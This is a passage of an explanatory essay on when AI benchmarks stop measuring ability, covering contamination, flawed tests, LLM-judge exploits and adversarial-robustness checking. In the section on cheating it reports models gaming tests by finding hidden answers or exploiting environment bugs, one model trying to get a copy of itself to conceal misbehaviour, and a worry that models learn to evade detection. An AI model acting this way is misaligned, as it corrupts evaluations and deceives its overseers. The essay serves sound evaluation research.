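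GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7% right and GPT-5.4 got 70.7%, so the error rate fell by about half. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3%. On questions like the one about the rental car, GPT-4o got none right and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, got 73%. An error rate of one in five is still high for questions that are supposed to be trivial. But Tang looked for kinds of question that models had been getting wrong, so this rate is weak evidence of how often the same models fail on ordinary ones. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models got at least 96% right on a single attempt.

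Ten of Tang's questions defeated none of the eight models, and three defeated all of them on every attempt. Those three might test an ability that all the models lack, or their official answers might be wrong. In either case, even the best model would fail them. Tang did not test any people, so the results can't rule out wrong answers. Some of the official answers are debatable. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore, and the official answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there. But a sensible owner might walk over first to ask whether the broken boat is fit to sail.

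BrainBench also contains hints of the backsliding that Davis described. GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o Mini, had the best score in three of the 20 categories. On questions with nested negations or exceptions, GPT-4o Mini got 73% right and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking got 47%. These percentages are based on very few answers. Tang reports ten attempts per question, but the total of 300 answers per model implies only three attempts. Each model would then have 15 answers per category, and the gap on negations would be 11 right answers against 7, which one or two questions could account for.

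### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent change has come in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. When Marcus disputed Alexander's victory in 2025, he mentioned that systems still did poorly on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a system has to work out each game's rules and goal by exploring. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. The best of the leading models tested at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

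By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize uses the Standard score, 62.7%, to compare models from different developers.

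A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, but never below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

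Much of what looked like an inability to work out the games was therefore a memory problem. Whether that problem should count against Astra depends on the claim being tested. Anyone asking whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game has good reason to use the higher score. ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should also be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra still falls well short.

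People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. At launch, the gap between 0.50% and an ordinary person's score was therefore about half as wide as the gap between 0.50% and 100%.

ARC Prize had expected that even after systems could solve a game, they might still need many more actions than a person. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. A near-zero score in March had not meant that the ability was years away.

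ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether the older failures have survived in new forms, because it tests skills that the earlier versions did not, such as exploring and choosing goals. Its games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which is one reason ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

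## High scores without the ability

When a system scores almost perfectly, as Astra did, critics can find few failures. Anyone who still doubts that the system has the ability has to argue that the score doesn't show it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine built to pass a one-hour Turing test. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might keep those replies consistent by writing what one particular person would say. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It would have a sensible answer to anything the judge might say, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster"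 and that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. A machine with that capacity and no intelligence refutes this view even if nobody can build it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until somebody finds out how he does it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

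Block's machine weakens a pass as evidence of intelligence only if the system taking the test might be such a machine. Block roughly estimates that 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. A smaller version would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say. On the same figures, it would still need 10^90 replies for the judge's sixth remark, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

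In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test can't strictly prove intelligence. But he argues that, given very weak assumptions about what can physically exist, a pass can come so close to proof that the difference doesn't matter in practice. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he worked out how long a test such a machine could pass, which his blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts at no more than a few seconds. Shieber claims to have refuted Block's argument that passing isn't enough for intelligence, but not to have shown that it is enough.

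Block had anticipated part of this and replied that physical limits are irrelevant to a claim about what intelligence is. He also thought a variant of his machine might be feasible. People in a long test misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most of them might need far fewer stored conversations, along with some tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's calculation covers only a machine that relies on memory alone, so people have to test how far a mixture of memory and tricks could get.

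The calculation also assumes an open conversation. A benchmark with 500 fixed questions needs only 500 stored answers, which would fit on any phone. A lookup machine that had the answers could therefore get full marks on most benchmarks, even if it would fail within a minute of conversation.

### Answers in the training data

A language model can pick up those answers in training without anyone intending it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each a real request to fix or improve one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model is given the request and the code from before the original fix, and it passes if its own change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. The original fixes are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code.

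OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how the company looked for contamination. GPT-5 prompted three other models about each problem, varying its approach over 15 turns, to test whether they could supply details its questions hadn't revealed. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the request for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only the problem's ID.

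OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the request, so they rejected changes that worked. Others checked for features nobody had asked for. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had picked problems on which a strong model often failed.

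Unlike these flaws, which lower scores, contamination raises them. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no system could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%. A model near that ceiling has either solved almost every fair problem or passed some unfair ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is evidence that it passed unfair ones. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the request didn't spell out, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it.

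Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, so knowledge of the answers could account for a gain that large. OpenAI is therefore right that the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. It has less support for its broader claim that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the test, because it doesn't report how many problems each model recognised or how much recognising them raised the model's score. The 31 problems are too few to explain why one model scores 80% and another 30%.

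A direct way to measure contamination is to test a model on new questions. Fodor cites SciEval, a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but 26% of newly generated ones. The gap is a fair estimate of contamination only if the new questions were no harder than the old ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% broken, and a group of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

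This time some of the faults raised scores. For 9.4% of the problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests let incomplete work pass. The agents' most common complaint was the same for 4.1%. The other broken problems were mostly unfair to the model. A model that failed all of those would score at most about 75% by the engineers' figures or 77% by the agents', but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least a few dozen problems that the reviewers thought unfair. It may have guessed what the tests wanted or remembered the original code, or the reviewers may have been too harsh.

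### Fooling the grader

Essays and advice can't be tested the way code can, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) tested three of these benchmarks with a "null model", a program that gives the same output to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a reference model. The null model's win rate was 76.9%, or 86.5% after the usual correction for answer length, compared with a corrected rate of 57.5% for the best verified result from a real system. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, at least as good as the best real systems.

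The experiment shows a weakness in the judge, an older version of GPT-4, and nothing about the ability of the models that the benchmark was ranking. Fodor, who says such output fooled the judges about 80% of the time, nevertheless takes it as a sign that language models don't understand what they read. Simple methods rarely fooled the judge. Constant messages containing only self-praise or a request to win succeeded less than 1% of the time.

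Zheng and colleagues designed their output without using the benchmarks' questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have stopped it. But anybody who read a single answer would have noticed that it had nothing to do with the question. Subtler biases are harder to catch by reading answers. Automatic judges tend to favour certain lengths and styles, so a model may score higher because of its style even if nobody planned it, and its answers will look normal.

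Gaming one part of a score can also backfire. Sourav, He and colleagues (2026), in *Matter to Mechanism*, built a benchmark from 2,645 materials-science papers, many of them about batteries. A system reads about a problem, such as a battery material that loses capacity, and has to propose a remedy and explain how it would work. The overall score is a weighted average of six components, each between 0 and 1. Sourav and colleagues wrote 75 deceptive answers in each of three styles and compared them with the originals:

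| Style | Fit to the problem | Specific mechanism | Plausibility | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffed with jargon | +0.068 | −0.131 | −0.158 | −0.035 |
| Repeating the problem's own terms | +0.133 | −0.130 | −0.089 | −0.035 |
| Long, empty reasoning | +0.060 | −0.149 | −0.131 | −0.054 |

All three styles improved the apparent fit to the problem but lowered the overall score. Repeating the problem's terms added about 0.027 to the total, because fit has a weight of 0.20, and losses on other components subtracted more than twice that. These losses are substantial on this benchmark, where the published hypotheses average 0.467 and the best AI system averages 0.427.

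The fit component looks weak on its own because the published hypotheses scored lower on it than those of every AI system. Combining it with components that reward different things made it harder to exploit. This result may not hold for poor answers, though. The specificity score fell by 0.13 or more, so the original answers must have averaged at least 0.13, but most of the AI systems averaged about 0.04. A system that already scores so low on specificity might still gain from repeating the question. The three styles were also fairly crude, whereas Zheng and colleagues tuned their output to beat the judge.

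### Cheating on the task

Systems that write and run code can sometimes exploit the scoring. Fodor mentions RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, on which models several times produced work that earned high automatic scores but was rejected by reviewers for breaking the instructions.

The problem was severe enough in June 2026 to ruin a measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the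 expected answer instead of solving the problem. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. An invented example shows why they differ so much. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester leaves those tasks out. Without cheating, it might have solved none of the four or all of them, so its honest success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Leaving the four tasks out amounts to assuming that it would have solved them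 as often as the others, which overestimates its success rate if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR turned to other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

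When a model passes a task by cheating, the pass doesn't show whether it has the skill the task was supposed to measure. The model may still have that skill, just as a student who looks at a neighbour's paper may have known the answer. Finding a hidden answer may even take considerable programming skill, but that isn't the skill being tested.

### Who could have used the exploit

An exploit weakens a particular system's score only if that system could have used it. Let u be the probability that a system without the ability used the exploit, and g the probability that it would otherwise have passed through luck or shortcuts. Then

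P(pass | not able) = u + (1 − u) × g

Suppose again that an able system passes with probability 0.95 and that g is 0.3. If u is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02, so a pass is almost no evidence of ability. If testers can reduce u to 0.05, the ratio is 0.95/0.335, or about 2.8, close to the 3.2 it would be with no exploit.

Sometimes the circumstances rule out an exploit. A model can't have memorised a fix that programmers wrote after its training ended, and a model that only answers multiple-choice questions can't search the computer for hidden tests. But a model could have memorised material in a benchmark published after its training ended, because the material may be older than the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for example, came out in August 2024 but uses fixes that programmers had already published.

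In other cases testers have to check, and the right check depends on the exploit. New questions remove the advantage of memorised answers, but giving every model the same practice beforehand would not. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal that it remembered an answer, as it did with GPT-5.2, but a model can remember something without writing it down. New questions don't help against the null model, but reading its answers is enough to expose it. To catch cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's, testers have to read the record of what the model did, because new tasks in the same faulty environment would have the same loopholes. Either inspection or further questioning would expose Block's machine. An inspector would find the list of conversations, and a judge who kept talking after the hour was up would reach the end of it.

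Testers can discard a false pass after inspecting it, but they still need an attempt made without cheating. They can get one by closing the loophole and running the task again. Clearer rules might also help, since METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

Inspectors also can't discount cheating they fail to detect. METR saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by finding such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If so, a clean record from a more capable model would be weaker evidence that it had passed honestly.

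## Criteria for keeping, repairing or dropping a benchmark

Whether to keep a flawed benchmark depends on what people want to conclude from its scores, because it can be useless for one purpose and good enough for another. SWE-bench Verified, for example, no longer separates the leading models but can still distinguish strong models from weak ones.

### Four claims that a score may support

People usually cite a score to show that one system is better than another, that a system has some ability, that systems are making progress, or that a system won't fail when it matters. An endless supply of failure cases affects these claims very differently.

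Adversarial generation does the least damage to comparisons between systems. If system A fails on one item in a hundred and system B on one in ten, A is still better, however many failures of both a critic collects. The failures threaten the comparison only if they show that one system relies on a shortcut that the other hasn't learned.

How much failures count against a claim of ability depends on how common they are and what causes them. Frequent failures, or failures caused by the same shortcut that produces the right answers, are good evidence that the ability is missing. Even if a critic can always find another failure, that doesn't show how common failures are or what causes them.

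Systems can make progress even if their failures never run out, as long as the failures become rarer. Saturation and contamination are bigger problems than an endless supply of failures, because saturation can hide progress and contamination can raise scores when there hasn't been any.

An endless supply of failures by itself refutes only the claim that a system won't fail when it matters. If a forger can keep producing fakes that fool an airport's passport-checking program, the program's score of 99.9% on ordinary fakes is of little use, because he will submit the ones that work. If nobody is trying to fool the system, the importance of such failures depends on how often they occur in use and how much harm they do.

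### Published criteria

Bowman and Dahl propose that a language benchmark should be valid, have reliable answers, have enough items to detect real differences, and discourage biased systems. In 2021 they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, general language task met all four criteria.

Bowman and Dahl consider a benchmark valid if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task. Its items must cover the full range of language used in the chosen domain and plausibly test every skill involved. They must also have so few shortcuts that no system can get near human scores without those skills. An improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to check validity and no easy way to write suitable items. Experts tend to write items about the features of language they already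 study. Paid non-experts write many easy, repetitive items. Adversarial filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the adversary model has already mastered.

Reliable answers are hard to get when people interpret an item differently. Whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich" depends on what counts as a sandwich. Most Americans would probably say a burrito isn't one, but some officials have argued that it is. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the items across several natural language inference datasets. On such items, a system can learn from the training data which answer most people give, while each person who takes the test reports only their own view. The system may then outscore every individual without understanding the sentences any better. Benchmark designers can discard these items, or they can offer a debatable answer alongside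 plainly wrong ones, so that any sound system would choose the debatable one.

The number of items a benchmark needs depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose that two systems' true scores differ by δ, and that on a share d of the items exactly one of them is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test needs roughly

n ≈ 8d / δ²

items. Systems that score 80% and 81% might disagree in this way on 5% of the items, so about 4,000 items would be enough. Bowman and Dahl also put the number at a few thousand. They say that an improvement from 98% to 98.1%, which likewise removes a twentieth of the errors, would take about a hundred times as many. That would be right if d stayed the same, but systems that make a tenth as many mistakes should also disagree about a tenth as often. The formula then gives 40,000 items, only ten times as many. By their estimate, 500,000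 items with ten people labelling each would cost over a million dollars, so at the same rates 40,000 would cost less than $100,000.

The bias criterion concerns harm more than measurement. A benchmark built from ordinary text can reward a system for repeating that text's prejudices, such as associating typically white male names with law and medicine more closely than typically Black female names. Bowman and Dahl recommend running separate bias tests alongside the main benchmark. They accept that a system can be good at understanding language and still be prejudiced, so failing this criterion is a reason not to make a benchmark a target, even if its scores are accurate.

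These criteria describe a good benchmark but give little guidance on what to do with a bad one. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start instead from the claim that a benchmark result is used to support. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it could answer the questions in an algebra textbook, which anyone can check directly. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because mathematical reasoning is a construct, an ability nobody can observe directly.

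Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. Disputes about machine intelligence are mostly about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures. The table gives their assessment of GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, based on the evidence in the paper that introduced it:

| Kind of validity | Question | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover everything relevant? | Experts wrote them, but some topics may be missing |
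| Criterion | Does the score agree with, or predict, a result that people already trust? | Experts beat non-experts, but there is no comparison with real graduate exams |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the ability and nothing else? | It may reflect specialist knowledge or memorisation instead of reasoning |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | There is no comparison with other science tests or question formats |
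| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | They may wrongly infer general reasoning and replace workers with an unsuitable system |

The claim determines which of these gaps matter. Someone who claims only that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology needs to show that GPQA covers those subjects and that the result holds elsewhere. A claim about other science exams also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict results on them. A claim about general reasoning requires all five kinds of validity. A test can be useful for prediction even when nobody knows what ability it measures. Olympiad scores would be good evidence about a model's performance in algebra if they reliably predicted its algebra scores, whether they reflected reasoning or pattern recognition.

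*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is harsher, calling many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. This is plausible for a benchmark used only to support claims about reasoning or intelligence. It is too strong for comparisons, since different benchmarks can rank systems similarly even if nobody has shown what they measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, fits the evidence better. It treats validity as several separate properties and allows that a benchmark can be useful for detecting a meaningful change in a system without being a good measure of a broad ability.

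The framework of Salaudeen and colleagues doesn't settle the hardest cases. They say that a claim about a construct needs a "nomological network", a map of how abilities relate to one another and to observable results. Psychologists have drawn such maps for human intelligence, but Salaudeen and colleagues say that no explicit one exists yet for AI. They also describe their ratings of how well GPQA supports each claim as subjective.

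### Seven questions that decide a case

When judging a particular benchmark, it helps to ask first how many tries each failure took. If a system's true accuracy is 99%, three or more failures in twenty random tries would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. Such a result favours dropping the benchmark as a measure of the system's reliability, while a failure that takes thousands of tries does not. If critics haven't recorded their attempts, others can draw a few hundred new items at random and count the failures.

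It also matters whether the item would arise in ordinary use. A benchmark score is a poor guide for users if the system often fails on things they ask. Testers can check this by sampling records of real use or by having people write items without seeing the system. Records can mislead because people's questions depend on what they think a product can do, as Bowman and Dahl point out. If users have given up asking an assistant to do sums, its records will show few arithmetic errors. Researchers also tend to neglect the people who use these systems. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers, of which 83% evaluated technical performance and only 30% included an evaluation centred on people.

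Before counting a failure against a system, testers should have several competent people answer the item without seeing the official answer or the system's. If they agree with the official answer, the failure counts, and enough such failures are a reason to drop the benchmark. If they disagree with one another, the item is at fault. When people disagree about many of the benchmark's own items, that is a reason to repair it by removing those items or accepting more than one answer.

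One of the strongest reasons to drop a benchmark as a measure of ability is that a system's passes and failures have the same cause. To test for this, researchers need to have a specific shortcut in mind and write new items, some on which the shortcut gives the right answer and others, no harder for people, on which it gives the wrong one. If the system passes when the shortcut works and fails when it doesn't, its passes are poor evidence of ability. Experiments like this showed that BERT had learned statistical regularities in its logic puzzles. If the system does equally well on both kinds of item, the failures probably have some other cause, and the passes keep most of their value as evidence.

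A benchmark should also separate the systems that people want to compare. If the best systems score about the same, which the saturation index is meant to detect, people choosing among them should use another test. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this needn't be a fault. If the test is valid and the top systems score near its ceiling, they may have mastered the task. Testers can check by giving the same systems a larger set of new items from the same task, including rare and difficult ones. If clear gaps appear, the old test was too small or too easy and needs extending. If the systems all do well again, the developers have succeeded and can move on to something harder.

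The case for dropping a benchmark as a measure of ability is also strong if a system could have got the score without the ability. The more of the score it could have got that way, the stronger the case. To check, testers can delete the information needed to answer, submit a program that gives the same output every time, replace published items with new ones, or read the record of what the system did.

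The last criterion is whether independent tests agree. If a system does well on one test of an ability and badly on all the others, its high score probably comes from something peculiar to that test. Tests count as independent only if they have different flaws. Researchers should also check whether tests of different abilities diverge. If scores on a reasoning test correlate as closely with scores on a factual recall test as with scores on other reasoning tests, it may not be measuring reasoning. This is difficult to check with language models, because larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. Comparing models of similar overall strength would help, and so would publishing which items each model got right, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends.

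How much each answer matters depends on the claim. For a comparison, it matters most whether the test separates the systems and whether other tests rank them the same way. For a claim about ability, it matters most why the systems passed. A benchmark can therefore be worth keeping for one purpose and dropping for another. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, likewise propose criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or partially, and say that researchers have had little guidance on when to do so. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that designers write the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark before they release it. This would make it harder for people to keep a test only as long as they like its results.

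### Why security needs the worst case

Security is the clearest case for judging a system by its worst results. In computer vision, an adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Random testing is a poor way to find such weaknesses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. The probability that a million random tests would reveal a failure is

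1 − (1 − 10^-9)^(10^6) ≈ 0.001

so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a failure to happen by chance.

Researchers therefore measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst change an attacker may make. If v is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and xᵢ′ can be any picture within the permitted distance of the original xᵢ, then

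robust accuracy = [min v(x₁′) + min v(x₂′) + … + min v(xₙ′)] / n

Researchers can't try every permitted change, so they run an attack, a program that searches for harmful changes, and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. For a given set of pictures, this count can be too high, because a weak attack misses some harmful changes, but it can never be too low.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including how much he can change an input. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to test or trivially false. An attacker who could change a picture as much as he liked could replace a cat with a dog. They also argue that an attack that exceeds the stated limit doesn't refute the claim. Critics of language benchmarks need a similar rule, since a failure counts only if the item belongs to the task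 the system is supposed to handle.

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial examples, and most have failed. Many attacks work by calculating which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error. One defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the network's output change abruptly, so the attacker can no longer use this calculation to choose which pixels to change. The harmful changes may still exist, but this kind of attack can't find them.

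Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied thirteen defences from leading conferences, including this one. Nearly all the developers had tested their defences against attacks meant to be adapted to them, but some had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues designed a new attack for each defence, using only known techniques. These attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences and showed that most gave no protection at all.

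The defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails. Training a classifier on adversarial examples has held up better than other methods. But a useless defence could withstand a weak attack about as easily as a good one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so a high score against such an attack is almost no evidence of safety.

### Checking that an attack was strong enough

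When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces the binarization test to help tell which. The test modifies a copy of the classifier so that it has adversarial examples, then checks whether the attack can find any.

The tester makes two groups of slightly altered copies of one picture. The inner copies lie well within the permitted distance of the original, and the boundary copies lie exactly at the limit. He replaces only the classifier's last layer, using a new one with two possible answers, and trains it to answer 0 for the original and the inner copies and 1 for the boundary copies. If the layer learns this perfectly, every boundary copy is an adversarial example, because it is within the permitted distance and gets a different answer from the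 original. The tester then runs the original attack on the modified classifier. He repeats this for many pictures, and the test score is the share for which the attack finds a change that flips the answer. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

The test is informative only if it is hard enough. To check this, the tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack tried. If the random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack does, even a poor attack would pass.

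Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, some of them also in the 2020 study, and the original attacks failed it in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test. Part of the network had kept adjusting during the attack, which interfered with the search. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, but the original attack had ignored the detector. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

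Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the researchers had set a sound attack to change the classifier's answer rather than make it wrong, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Failing doesn't prove that the defence is useless either. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failure to finding an error in a mathematical proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem without showing that it is false.

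Language models make this kind of checking harder. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic attacks on them were still less effective than human attackers, and often failed even against models with no added defences. With image models, testers could check an attack by removing the limit on how much it could change the picture. If it still failed, the attack was faulty. This check doesn't carry over to language models, because even attacks with no such limit often fail unless people put in considerable effort. People may also disagree about whether a model's reply is harmful, and so about whether an attack succeeded. But testers could still plant a weakness, by training a model to make a particular mistake, and see whether the people hunting for failures find it. If they don't,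 their failure to find mistakes in other models is weak evidence that those models make none.

### Three cases

The table applies the seven questions to the published Winograd schemas, SWE-bench Verified, and the defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%.

| Question | Winograd schemas | SWE-bench Verified | Claim of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tries did a failure take? | Few on altered sentences: GPT-3.5 got about a third wrong | Failures are on the published items, so nobody had to search | The corrected attack succeeded on nearly every picture |
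| Would the item arise in ordinary use? | Yes, the altered sentences are ordinary English | Yes, but some hidden tests check for things nobody requested | It doesn't matter, because the attacker chooses |
| Do competent people agree on the answer? | Mostly | Not on at least 16% of the problems | Yes, the changes are very small |
| Do failures and passes share a cause? | Partly, through word associations | Often not: faulty tests reject good code | The weak attack explains the apparent passes |
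| Does the test still separate systems? | Not the best ones | Not the best ones | Only if every defence faces a strong attack |
| Could the score have been had without the ability? | Partly, through shortcuts or memory | Partly, by remembering published fixes | Yes, through a weak attack |
| Do independent tests agree? | Not for GPT-3.5 on altered sentences | Uncertain, as SWE-Bench Pro has many faulty items too | No, a better attack gave 1% or less |
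| Decision | Drop as a measure of common sense | Repair for rough comparisons, replace for the best models | Reject the claim and test again |

The Winograd schemas can still serve as a minimum requirement, since failing them remains evidence that a system lacks the ability they test. If a current model did much better on altered sentences, that would be a reason to trust the model more, but not to rely again on a published test it may have memorised.

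Removing the faulty problems would make SWE-bench Verified fairer to models that write good code, but models could still reproduce published fixes they had memorized. People comparing the leading models therefore need new problems. In the robustness case, the attack needs replacing, but the pictures are fine.

### Where the two camps would still disagree

People who agree on all seven answers may still disagree about what the ability is. Suppose a system gets 98% of ordinary reasoning problems right and its mistakes have nothing to do with shortcuts. Someone who thinks reasoning has to hold up under every irrelevant change will say the system can't reason, while someone who accepts that people can reason despite occasional mistakes will say it reasons imperfectly. Finding another hundred failures wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both already expect the system to make more mistakes.

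They would also disagree about what to do when some of the questions can't be answered yet, which is common. *The Benchmark Trap* effectively puts the burden of proof on the people who use a benchmark, so a score without evidence of validity counts for very little. A defender would treat the same score as weak evidence and revise their view when better evidence arrives. The dispute matters most for new abilities, because nobody has had time to validate a test for them.

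Researchers also disagree about how far the worst-case standard should apply outside security. Carlini and colleagues see robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities in its own right. Classifiers that are more accurate than people on ordinary pictures can drop to the level of guessing after small changes, which suggests to Carlini and colleagues that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. They also note that people who have little time to look appear vulnerable to some adversarial pictures. The comparison is unequal, because an attacker can often calculate exactly how a classifier will respond to each pixel but can't do this for a person. A critic can reply that people cope with a lot of deliberate deception without anyone having to protect them.

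People who agree about the evidence can still make different decisions because the consequences of a mistake differ. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend demanding more evidence when more harm is possible. For example, a system that decides which patients to treat first would have to meet stricter conditions than one that solves puzzles in a game, and its results would need independent replication. A hospital might reasonably reject a system whose score would be good enough for a games company.
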